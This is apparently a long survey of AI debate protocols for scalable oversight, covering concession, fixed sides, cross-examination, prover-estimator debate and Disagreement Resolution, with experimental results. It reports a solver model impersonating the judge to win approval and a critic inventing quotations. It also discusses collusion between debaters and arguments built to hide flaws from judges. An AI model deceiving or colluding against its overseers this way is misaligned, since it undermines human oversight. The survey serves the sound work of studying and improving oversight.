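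Commitment helps the honest player because there is only one lie to refute. If the liar has said 8, the honest player needs only pixels that fit the true digit better than an 8. Without commitment, the honest player has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels, while the liar waits to see which of them still looks plausible. Commitment also removed most of the advantage of moving second. With four pixels, the order of play changed the honest player's win rate by 17.4 points when the liar was uncommitted, but by only 2.9 points when the liar was committed.

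Some lies still worked even when the player was committed to them, mostly false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't show that a stroke was missing. A binding claim is therefore of limited use if the opponent can't present the evidence that would refute it.

The experiment supports holding a debater to its main answer, but it is much weaker evidence about concession. Neither player could concede anything, and the honest player always knew the truth, so the experiment did not test a debater that discovers halfway through that it is wrong, or one that would drop a bad argument but keep its answer. Statements in a real debate can also be false or ambiguous, unlike pixels. And a judge in a real debate may notice that a debater has changed its answer and hold this against it, which the network could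 not do.

### Debates with assigned sides

Three studies from 2024 tested debates in which language models were assigned sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. They debated for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story.

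In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had no help. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, the figures were 78% and 54%. Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made the model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, which is good evidence for keeping an opponent in place.

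The debaters were models whose earlier training had encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. This happened less with the stories because they contained many quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. On other question sets, such as the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, the models often conceded, and rewriting their instructions did not stop them.

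Khan and colleagues regard these concessions as a defect in the experiment. If the debater assigned the wrong answer always concedes, the judge scores 100%, but only because that debater already knew the answer. The judge would get no such help on a question that the debaters can't answer, so a high false-side concession rate on easy questions is weak evidence of the rate on hard ones. They therefore recommend giving both debaters the same instructions, without telling either that its answer is wrong. They also recommend improving the debaters' persuasiveness instead of judge accuracy, because concessions can inflate accuracy.

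*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped most judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but it helped little or not at all on the other tasks.

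The best evidence for forbidding concession may come from the same study. The researchers took debates in which one debater was assigned the answer the model gave when asked directly, and compared them with cases in which a single adviser argued for that answer. When the answer was wrong, judges were much better at noticing the error in the debates, where an opponent argued against it. The opponent was a copy of the same model, so it was probably arguing against an answer it would have given itself. If it had been allowed to concede, it might well have done so, and the judge would have heard no objection to the wrong answer. When the model's answer was right, however, judges were somewhat less accurate with an opponent than without one.

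In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then had a small model debate copies of itself about the same kind of stories, and trained it to prefer the speeches that did best with the judge. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy.

The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little to this. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when they read two sets of speeches, one for each answer, whose writers had never seen the other side's case. Debates with one round, in which nobody could refute anything, worked as well as debates with two. The judge apparently benefited mostly from seeing a case for each answer. Assigned sides guarantee this, but the result gives little support to the idea that two debaters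 narrow a dispute to one decisive point.

The debaters of 2024 also fell far short of the ideal players the 2018 argument assumes. Khan and colleagues read the debates their human judges got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. A judge who concluded from a failed argument that no better one existed would often have been mistaken.

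### A critic that never gains by agreeing

In the mathematics experiment described earlier, from Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues tested fixed opposition with stronger models. A judge votes eight times on whether the final answer from the solver, Alice, is correct. If six votes go to her, she receives 0.75 and the critic, Bob, receives 0.25. Bob therefore never gains by agreeing with Alice, even when she is right.

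The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself, and Alice overtook it early in training. The researchers did not train the judge, so it could not learn to resist new tricks. Even so, accuracy held up when Bob took part. At its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice with this judge but without Bob and training her on the true answers.

Without Bob, Alice found some crude ways to deceive the judge. She began adding remarks to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge, or Bob, approving her work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop this impersonation when Bob took part, although she still relied on unjustified shortcuts.

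The researchers tried two sets of instructions for Bob. One asked him to confirm correct solutions. The other told him never to suggest that a solution was correct, because he might have missed a mistake. If he found no error, he was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. Under both sets, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because agreeing lowered his reward. Preliminary runs that allowed a draw performed the same as or worse than Alice alone.

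In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain why they want Bob to oppose every solution. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer, so they don't mind if Bob lies, provided that his attacks lead Alice to write correct solutions. Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to whatever Alice has written. In their view, this makes the protocol conservative, since Alice has to write a solution that convinces the judge despite his critique.

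They also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying to win. Two AIs that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The simplest way would be for Alice to give a false answer and Bob to concede. Banning concession prevents this, though Bob could still help Alice by making deliberately weak objections.

Requiring a debater to always oppose may also keep it from losing its skills. Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The DeepMind researchers saw no clear cycling when they matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, but they did not test whether Bob's fixed role was the reason.

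### Defending a falsehood

If a protocol assigns opposite answers, one debater may have to defend a false answer, and training will reward it for defending that answer well. The 2018 proposal avoids this by letting both debaters give the same answer. DeepMind replies that nobody will use one of the debaters, Bob, after training. But Bob and the other debater, Alice, are the same model, so training Bob also changes Alice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other. Separate models would avoid this interference but take twice as much memory. DeepMind's reply is incomplete because the researchers leave the question of how this training affects deception outside the debate to future work.

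Bob's behaviour gives some reason for concern. In one experiment, researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more reliable and improved her accuracy, but she also became more aggressive, writing in capital letters and making accusations of her own.

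As another remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest using a new pair of agents at every step. The agent that speaks for Alice at step seven would then have no reason to defend a lie or mistake from step two. But the judge would have to score each statement separately, which may be harder than deciding who won the whole debate.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Models also argue differently when they disagree with their assigned side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 on which all four models held their position when the wording changed, then had the models debate both sides with a weaker model as judge.

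All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told what the models believed, it usually rated the arguments that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also engaged more with the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems.

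If a model's beliefs are usually correct, the difference in persuasiveness helps the judge, because the wrong side gets the weaker advocate. But when the model is mistaken, which is when the judge most needs help, the debater with the right answer is less persuasive. The study can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because its questions had no agreed answers. The judge's own opinions also seem to have mattered a great deal. When both sides spoke at the same time, it chose the same position in about 85% of its repeated decisions on a question, whichever models were arguing.

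Letting the models choose their sides did not ensure that they argued for what they believed. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a debater as likely to disagree with it, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. If both debaters chose this way, they might both tell the judge what it already thought.

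A critic with a fixed side may have a further advantage if it always speaks last. When the debaters took turns, the judge in this study favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking at the same time, so the effect may depend on the judge or the questions.

### Leaving every dispute to the judge

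Fixed sides also create work for the judge. Once Bob has shown that the function returns 0 on [-3, -1], a candid Alice would admit that it is wrong. If she has to defend it, the judge must evaluate her defense. For a ten-thousand-line program, this could use up much of the effort that debate was supposed to save. Pairs of models that may revise their answers together, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, could settle such a point themselves.

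The trained Bob in the DeepMind study exposed real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also raised unnecessary disputes about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These objections seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, yet they sometimes earned him part of the reward, which gave him an incentive to keep making them.

Supporters of fixed sides can reply that two debaters may agree on something false, and the judge then needs someone to argue against it. How useful an opponent is depends on how often the debaters are wrong. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the model's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with a text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In most debates, then, the opponent was attacking a correct answer and making the judge's task harder. In the remaining 12 to 29%, the opponent challenged a mistake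 that agreement would have left unchallenged. Developers who want oversight mainly to catch mistakes may accept making the judge's task harder in the other debates.

This reply justifies keeping someone opposed to the main answer but doesn't require anyone to defend every supporting claim. Only the stricter 2018 argument, in which a single line of play represents all the others, gives a reason to punish Bob for withdrawing his point about duplicates.

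## The case for conceding claim by claim, on the record

A debater can admit a mistake without abandoning its answer if the rules treat the two separately. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI wrote rules under which debaters concede or contest objections one by one while the dispute over the main answer continues. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rules and the failures that led to them.

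People played the debaters, standing in for AI systems that know more than their judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

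### Why free-form debate failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers from an online marketplace judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable when the researchers brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each question.

The dishonest debater could usually avoid the weak part of its argument. It ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then added a question of its own. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered.

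In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Barnes compares the judge to someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand. Each physicist says the other's argument contains a flaw, and the listener can't tell which flaw to pursue. A judge could not have fixed this just by reading more carefully, but the debaters often know which flaw to pursue, so Barnes wanted rules that would use their knowledge.

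The dishonest debater also did well when it chose how to approach the question. It could make a series of true claims within a misleading framework, leaving the honest debater to attack that framework instead of presenting a case. Under the new rules, both debaters therefore write at the same time, and each must make its own argument as well as criticise the other's.

### How a round works

A round under the rules of Barnes and colleagues goes as follows:

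1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Each supports its position with two to four subclaims. The whole argument can have at most 250 characters.
3. Each objects to particular subclaims in the other's argument, or to the way they fit together, again within 250 characters.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
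5. If anyone has challenged an objection, a new round begins about one challenged objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
6. If nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it.

In the largest-number dispute, Alice claims that the function is correct. Bob objects for two reasons, the counterexample [-3, -1] and his mistaken point about duplicates. Alice objects to the second, and Bob should concede that point. His argument then includes her correction and still has the counterexample.

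If Bob challenged her objection instead, the next round might be about duplicates. He would lose that round and the whole debate, although his answer is right. This was a danger in the experiments because the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. They wanted the test to be hard, and later versions penalized debaters for making that choice. A debater with the right answer therefore has a good reason to concede its mistakes, since any mistake it defends could decide the debate.

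Alice has a harder choice, because Bob has also used the counterexample to object to her argument. If she challenges his objection, the next round is about a few lines of code that the judge can check. If she concedes it, her argument no longer shows that the function is correct. The judge then has to decide how much the concession should count, a question the researchers had not settled.

### Questioning an earlier copy

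Focusing on a single claim created another problem, because a short claim is often ambiguous out of context. In one physics debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use one meaning to defend the premise and the other to defend the conclusion.

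Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. But a hostile opponent could ask about so many things that nobody could complete the list. Cross-examination has much the same effect without a list.

The opponent questions a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent can ask the same question perhaps ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

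The saved copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose its answers to suit whichever meaning becomes convenient. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge that they conflict. In dialogue-game terms, the questions add to a debater's commitment store, which can include commitments about what it meant by its own words.

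Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

| Round | Dishonest debater | Honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To reach five primes up to 10, the dishonest debater needs three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the total is wrong. If "between" excludes 5, the debater counts no prime twice, but the second range contains only one prime, 7.

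Before objecting, the honest debater asks a saved copy to define "between 5 and 10" in mathematical symbols. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The honest debater can now object to the second count, and the judge only has to look for primes from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

People can't question saved copies of each other, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to the statement in question, have the opponent settle on an answer, and replay the debate from there. Another, which they had not tested, uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted his answer to later events, Bob's teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed point and answers the same question. Alice's teammate then sees both answers,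 and Alice's team wins the debate if her teammate correctly guesses which one came from Bob's teammate.

The evidence that cross-examination works was informal. The researchers thought it promising in several practical examples but expected that a dishonest debater might get around it by being evasive. If a debater won't say whether it accepts a claim and later relies on that claim, the opponent can at least show the judge the earlier refusal.

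Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does better if its copies give matching answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. The researchers suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two debaters use, at least one would gain by switching.

### Claims that both sides accept

Debaters can also use cross-examination to find out what they agree on before the main debate begins. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim that both accept must be true. If the judge finds convincing evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater should lose. Finding a lie can be much easier than comparing two complete cases.

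The assumption may be false, but the researchers argue that honesty is still a debater's best strategy if the judge usually prefers an honest debater to any dishonest opponent. They were less confident about training, where both debaters may start out somewhat dishonest. A judge who reliably favours only complete honesty would give neither debater much reason to become a little more honest.

The assumption is also risky because two copies of a model are likely to share its mistakes. When debaters concede claim by claim, one of them still argues against the main answer, but neither challenges a false premise that they both believe.

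In theory, cross-examination extends the questions a debate can settle from those in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which theorists believe is a larger class. For any problem in NEXP, a computer could verify a "yes" answer in exponential time if given a suitable proof, which might be exponentially long. Buhl and colleagues point out that the result requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and that debate may not work as well for debaters without it.

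The improvement comes from statements about things too large for the judge to read. Suppose a dishonest debater misreports the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The honest debater wants to ask what was in the computer's memory halfway through, attack whichever half contains an error, and repeat. But the memory is too large to describe in the debate, so the dishonest debater can give a vague description and reinterpret it after every attack.

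With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, about any single bit of memory at any step. The copy has no information about which half is in dispute. If it answers consistently, its answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes that record down. After *n* halvings, the debaters disagree about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits, the honest debater can cite the saved copy's conflicting answer.

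### What silence means

In the prime-counting debate, both sides say what they accept. More often, a debater simply fails to reply to something.

In American competitive debate, judges conventionally treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so that they don't have to guess what the other side would have said. But this rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer, and many debaters speak at around 300 words a minute. A team with limited time may do better to answer ten arguments badly than to answer nine well, because it can still lose on the one it left unanswered.

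Irving and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, since they want refuting one flawed argument to be enough to win. A debater with little space can then attack only the weakest argument it faces. The opponent has reason to offer only its safest arguments, because each additional one is another chance to lose. But a small mistake can then outweigh a strong case, as with Bob's point about duplicates.

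The rules of Barnes and colleagues make objections easy to answer. A debater only has to mark each one as conceded or challenged, so it can't lose a point by running out of space. The critic's task is also manageable, because the other side's argument contains at most four subclaims, which leaves about sixty characters for each if the critic objects to all four.

But silence about a subclaim still counts in its favour. If the debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge assumes that the remaining subclaims have no obvious flaws. That is reasonable only if the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

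### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes encountered the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water from one pipe would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

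A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing. But the researchers wanted judges to settle debates by checking a small claim, because comparing two long arguments would be much harder in a field the judges didn't understand.

An argument is *obfuscated* if it contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The claims about the factors of RSA-2048 are an example, and Barnes has sketched a more general recipe. To defend a false statement *F*, a debater chooses another statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true. It then claims two things:

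- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is false, it's the first claim, and if *A* is true, it's the second, because *F* is false. The opponent can't tell which to attack without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds of splitting it has 1,024 claims, only one of them false. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes later acknowledged that the method might not work for every statement, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

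Conceding claim by claim works badly against an argument made of 1,024 claims, each more than 99.9% likely to be true. An honest debater that concedes whatever it believes will concede them all, and so accept every premise of an argument whose conclusion it knows to be false. If it challenges one claim at random, that claim will almost certainly be true.

The honest debater could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would have no easy way to tell the two situations apart.

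### Giving probabilities instead of conceding

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that one debater should state probabilities instead of conceding or denying claims. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of her subclaims is to be true. In the version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, the debate goes like this:

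1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol compares these probabilities with the one Bob gave for the claim they are supposed to support. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
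5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. To calculate her reward in a round, the protocol draws one combination of true and false subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities. If the combination makes the current claim true, *M* = 1, and otherwise *M* = 0. If Bob's earlier probability for that claim was *p*, Alice receives

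*a* × (*M* − *p*),

where *a* is 1 if she said his probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. The protocol multiplies this by a weight that grows from round to round, so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or the judge exposes him. She also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

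Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into four ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that exactly one of her four claims is false, but not which one. He can say so by giving each claim a 75% chance of being true and giving no chance that all four are true. He couldn't express this by conceding or denying the claims one at a time.

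Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. Suppose she picks one and says 75% is too low, and the judge can check the claim directly. Three times in four the claim is true and she gains 0.25, and one time in four it is false and she loses 0.75, so on average she gains nothing. The result is the same if she says 75% is too high. Bob never concedes or denies anything, but his earlier probabilities stay on the record as commitments, and he can lose if his later ones contradict them.

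Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument meets a condition they call stability, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who can limit her average reward to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error, even if her argument is obfuscated. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

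The second proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training might not find him. The proof constructs him by gradient descent, which improves his estimates in small steps. Every step requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a question whose answer they needed the debate to find. The computing power that the proof allows Bob also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. In the comments on the post, Irving says that Bob must know whatever Alice knows, so the argument fails if she is a much stronger model.

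### Arguments that can survive an error

*Stability* measures how much an argument's conclusion depends on small errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

Suppose an argument has four true subclaims, any three of which are enough to establish its conclusion. To overturn it, Bob must make at least two of them false. If he does this every time, each subclaim is false at least half the time on average, so *ρ* is 2. If the conclusion needs all four subclaims, Bob can make one false at a time, chosen at random. Each is then false only a quarter of the time, but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 4.

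This affects how much training the debaters need. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take about 32 debates if *ρ* is 2 and about 1,024 if it is 4. Choosing one of the four subclaims at random each time would also take about 1,024, so the protocol saves no debates when an argument needs every step.

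Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence tend to be stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that majority will hold even if a few of them turn out to have serious flaws. But a single false step usually invalidates a mathematical proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

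If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her case even when it is correct. This is safe, but it leaves some questions unanswered even though both debaters know the answer. In her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol did not solve the examples that had led her to describe the problem. She had been looking for a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she pointed out that ignoring every suspicious argument had always been an option. She did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and Irving agreed.

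### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and began with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Stronger models replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaim several times, taking a majority vote.

The training had little effect. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

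Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from training. They call the problem structural rather than a result of the experiment's small scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They say the results do not refute the protocol.

The experiment also changed an important part of the protocol. In the theory, Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's, but the researchers trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts on each subclaim. It failed to learn even with this direct help, which suggests that the models lacked the basic skills the protocol needs. According to the paper's opening summary, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so the evidence for this is weak.

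Guan and Hou did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether stating probabilities protects an honest debater from obfuscation. They recommend testing the protocol on such arguments only after making sure that the final verdicts are reliable, the subclaims are relevant and the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

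## The case for letting debaters change their answer

Debaters who concede individual claims still defend opposite answers to the main question. A more permissive protocol would let a debater adopt the opponent's answer if the opponent has the better case. Jiang and colleagues built such a protocol, called Disagreement Resolution. They took the idea from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

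Proponents of letting debaters change their answers argue that a judge who can't follow either of two expert arguments may choose the more persuasive one, and debate rewards debaters for being persuasive. If the debaters can settle the dispute themselves, the judge only has to check what they agreed on. Otherwise, they may still narrow the dispute.

### From disagreement to agreement

The two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, they discuss the question for up to five turns. In each turn, both models go through the same steps at the same time:

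1. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the better argument on each. The aim is to isolate the *crux*, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion on which the disagreement depends.
2. Each updates its confidence in the two answers.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and restates its reasoning.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise another turn begins.

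The judge then reads both models' final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both models support.

If exactly one of the original answers is right, the discussion can end in three ways. The models may agree on the right answer (*truth consensus*), agree on the wrong one (an *agreement trap*), or still disagree after the last turn (*disagreement collapse*). A debate with fixed sides always ends in disagreement.

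One of the paper's examples is a puzzle in which 3, 3, 7 and 7 must each be used exactly once to make 24. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the models had to pick the correct intermediate result, 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 picked it, but GPT-4o picked 6, because 3 + 3 = 6, and offered the calculation 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. In the first turn each model adopted the other's answer, and in the second they swapped back. In the third, Claude identified the missing 7 and kept 3/7, and GPT-4o switched to it again, so the two agreed.

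GPT-4o reported high confidence after every switch. If it had kept its original answer in the first turn, when Claude gave up the correct answer, the discussion would have ended in an agreement trap.

### Why agreement might help a weak judge

Suppose a discussion ends in truth consensus with probability *t* and in an agreement trap with probability *e*. The judge always accepts an agreed answer. When the models still disagree, it picks the right answer with probability *q*, the same as after a debate. Its accuracy is *q* with debate, and with Disagreement Resolution it is

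*t* + *q* × (1 − *t* − *e*).

The second figure is higher exactly when

*t* / (*t* + *e*) > *q*.

The models' agreements must be right more often than the judge would be after a debate. A judge with no relevant ability can only guess, so *q* is 1/2 and the agreements need to be right just over half the time. If the judge is more accurate, the agreements must be right more often.

Jiang and colleagues state a theorem along these lines. For a sufficiently weak judge, they conclude, Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as debate. They assume that:

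- one of the two original answers is right;
- the judge is less capable than the better of the two models;
- the judge nearly always adopts an agreed answer, and otherwise nearly always picks one of the two on offer;
- the judge's choice between two answers approaches a coin toss as its ability falls to zero;
- both models are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

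If the judge is weaker than both models and their calibration is good enough, the advantage is strict.

The proof relies on calibration to make truth consensus common. Let *p* be a model's confidence in the right answer, and let *Z* be 1 if the model ends up holding that answer and 0 otherwise. The calibration score *β* is the average of (*Z* − *p*)², so lower is better. The paper argues that each model ends up wrong with probability at most 4*β*, and therefore that both end up right with probability at least 1 − 8*β*.

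This step fails as written because a model that is certain of the wrong answer has *p* = 0 and *Z* = 0, which gives it a perfect score although it is always wrong. The step works if *p* is the model's confidence in whichever answer it holds, and that confidence is at least one half.

Even with this repair, the guarantee is of little use for the models in the experiments. It puts truth consensus above 50% only if *β* is below 1/16, or about 0.06. The paper's figures, averaged over all turns, put *β* between 0.24 and 0.27 for the four models, which makes the lower bound, 1 − 8*β*, negative. The theorem shows how letting models agree could help a weak judge, but evidence that it did has to come from the experiments.

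### Results with weak judges

The researchers used three sets of expert-level exam questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept only the questions on which one model in the pair was right and the other wrong, 620 cases in all. Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges, which gave twelve combinations of question set, model pair and judge.

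The table shows average accuracy. The independent advisers each argued for an answer over five turns without seeing the other's case.

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

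Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations, and in eight of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gain was 27.5 percentage points. Both losses were with GPT-4o and Claude. It lost by 3.6 points on SuperGPQA with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and by 6.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam with Gemma as judge.

Debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than the judges scored after reading the debates. The judges also had to read up to ten arguments of 150 words each in a debate, whereas the Disagreement Resolution prompt contained only the final positions. Some of Disagreement Resolution's gain may therefore come from giving judges less to read.

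The comparison with independent advisers is more informative, because it shows whether talking to each other made the models more useful. Talking improved results by 13 points for GLM and Kimi. For GPT-4o and Claude, it made results slightly worse on average and much worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude had the right answer in 63.6% of those cases, and judges scored about 57% when they read the two independent arguments but about 38% after the models had talked.

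Disagreement Resolution also lost its advantage over debate with better judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind for the other two. The inequality implies this reversal when a judge is better at choosing between two arguments than the models are at settling their disagreement. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the reversal doesn't require a very capable judge.

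### How little the judge checks

The models agreed in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, they agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The judge's accuracy scores imply that at least 215 of the accepted answers were wrong.

The judge's instructions may have encouraged this. They included whether the models agreed, and directed the judge to rely on logical coherence instead of its knowledge of the subject. Two models that have just aligned their reasoning will usually look coherent, whether or not they are right.

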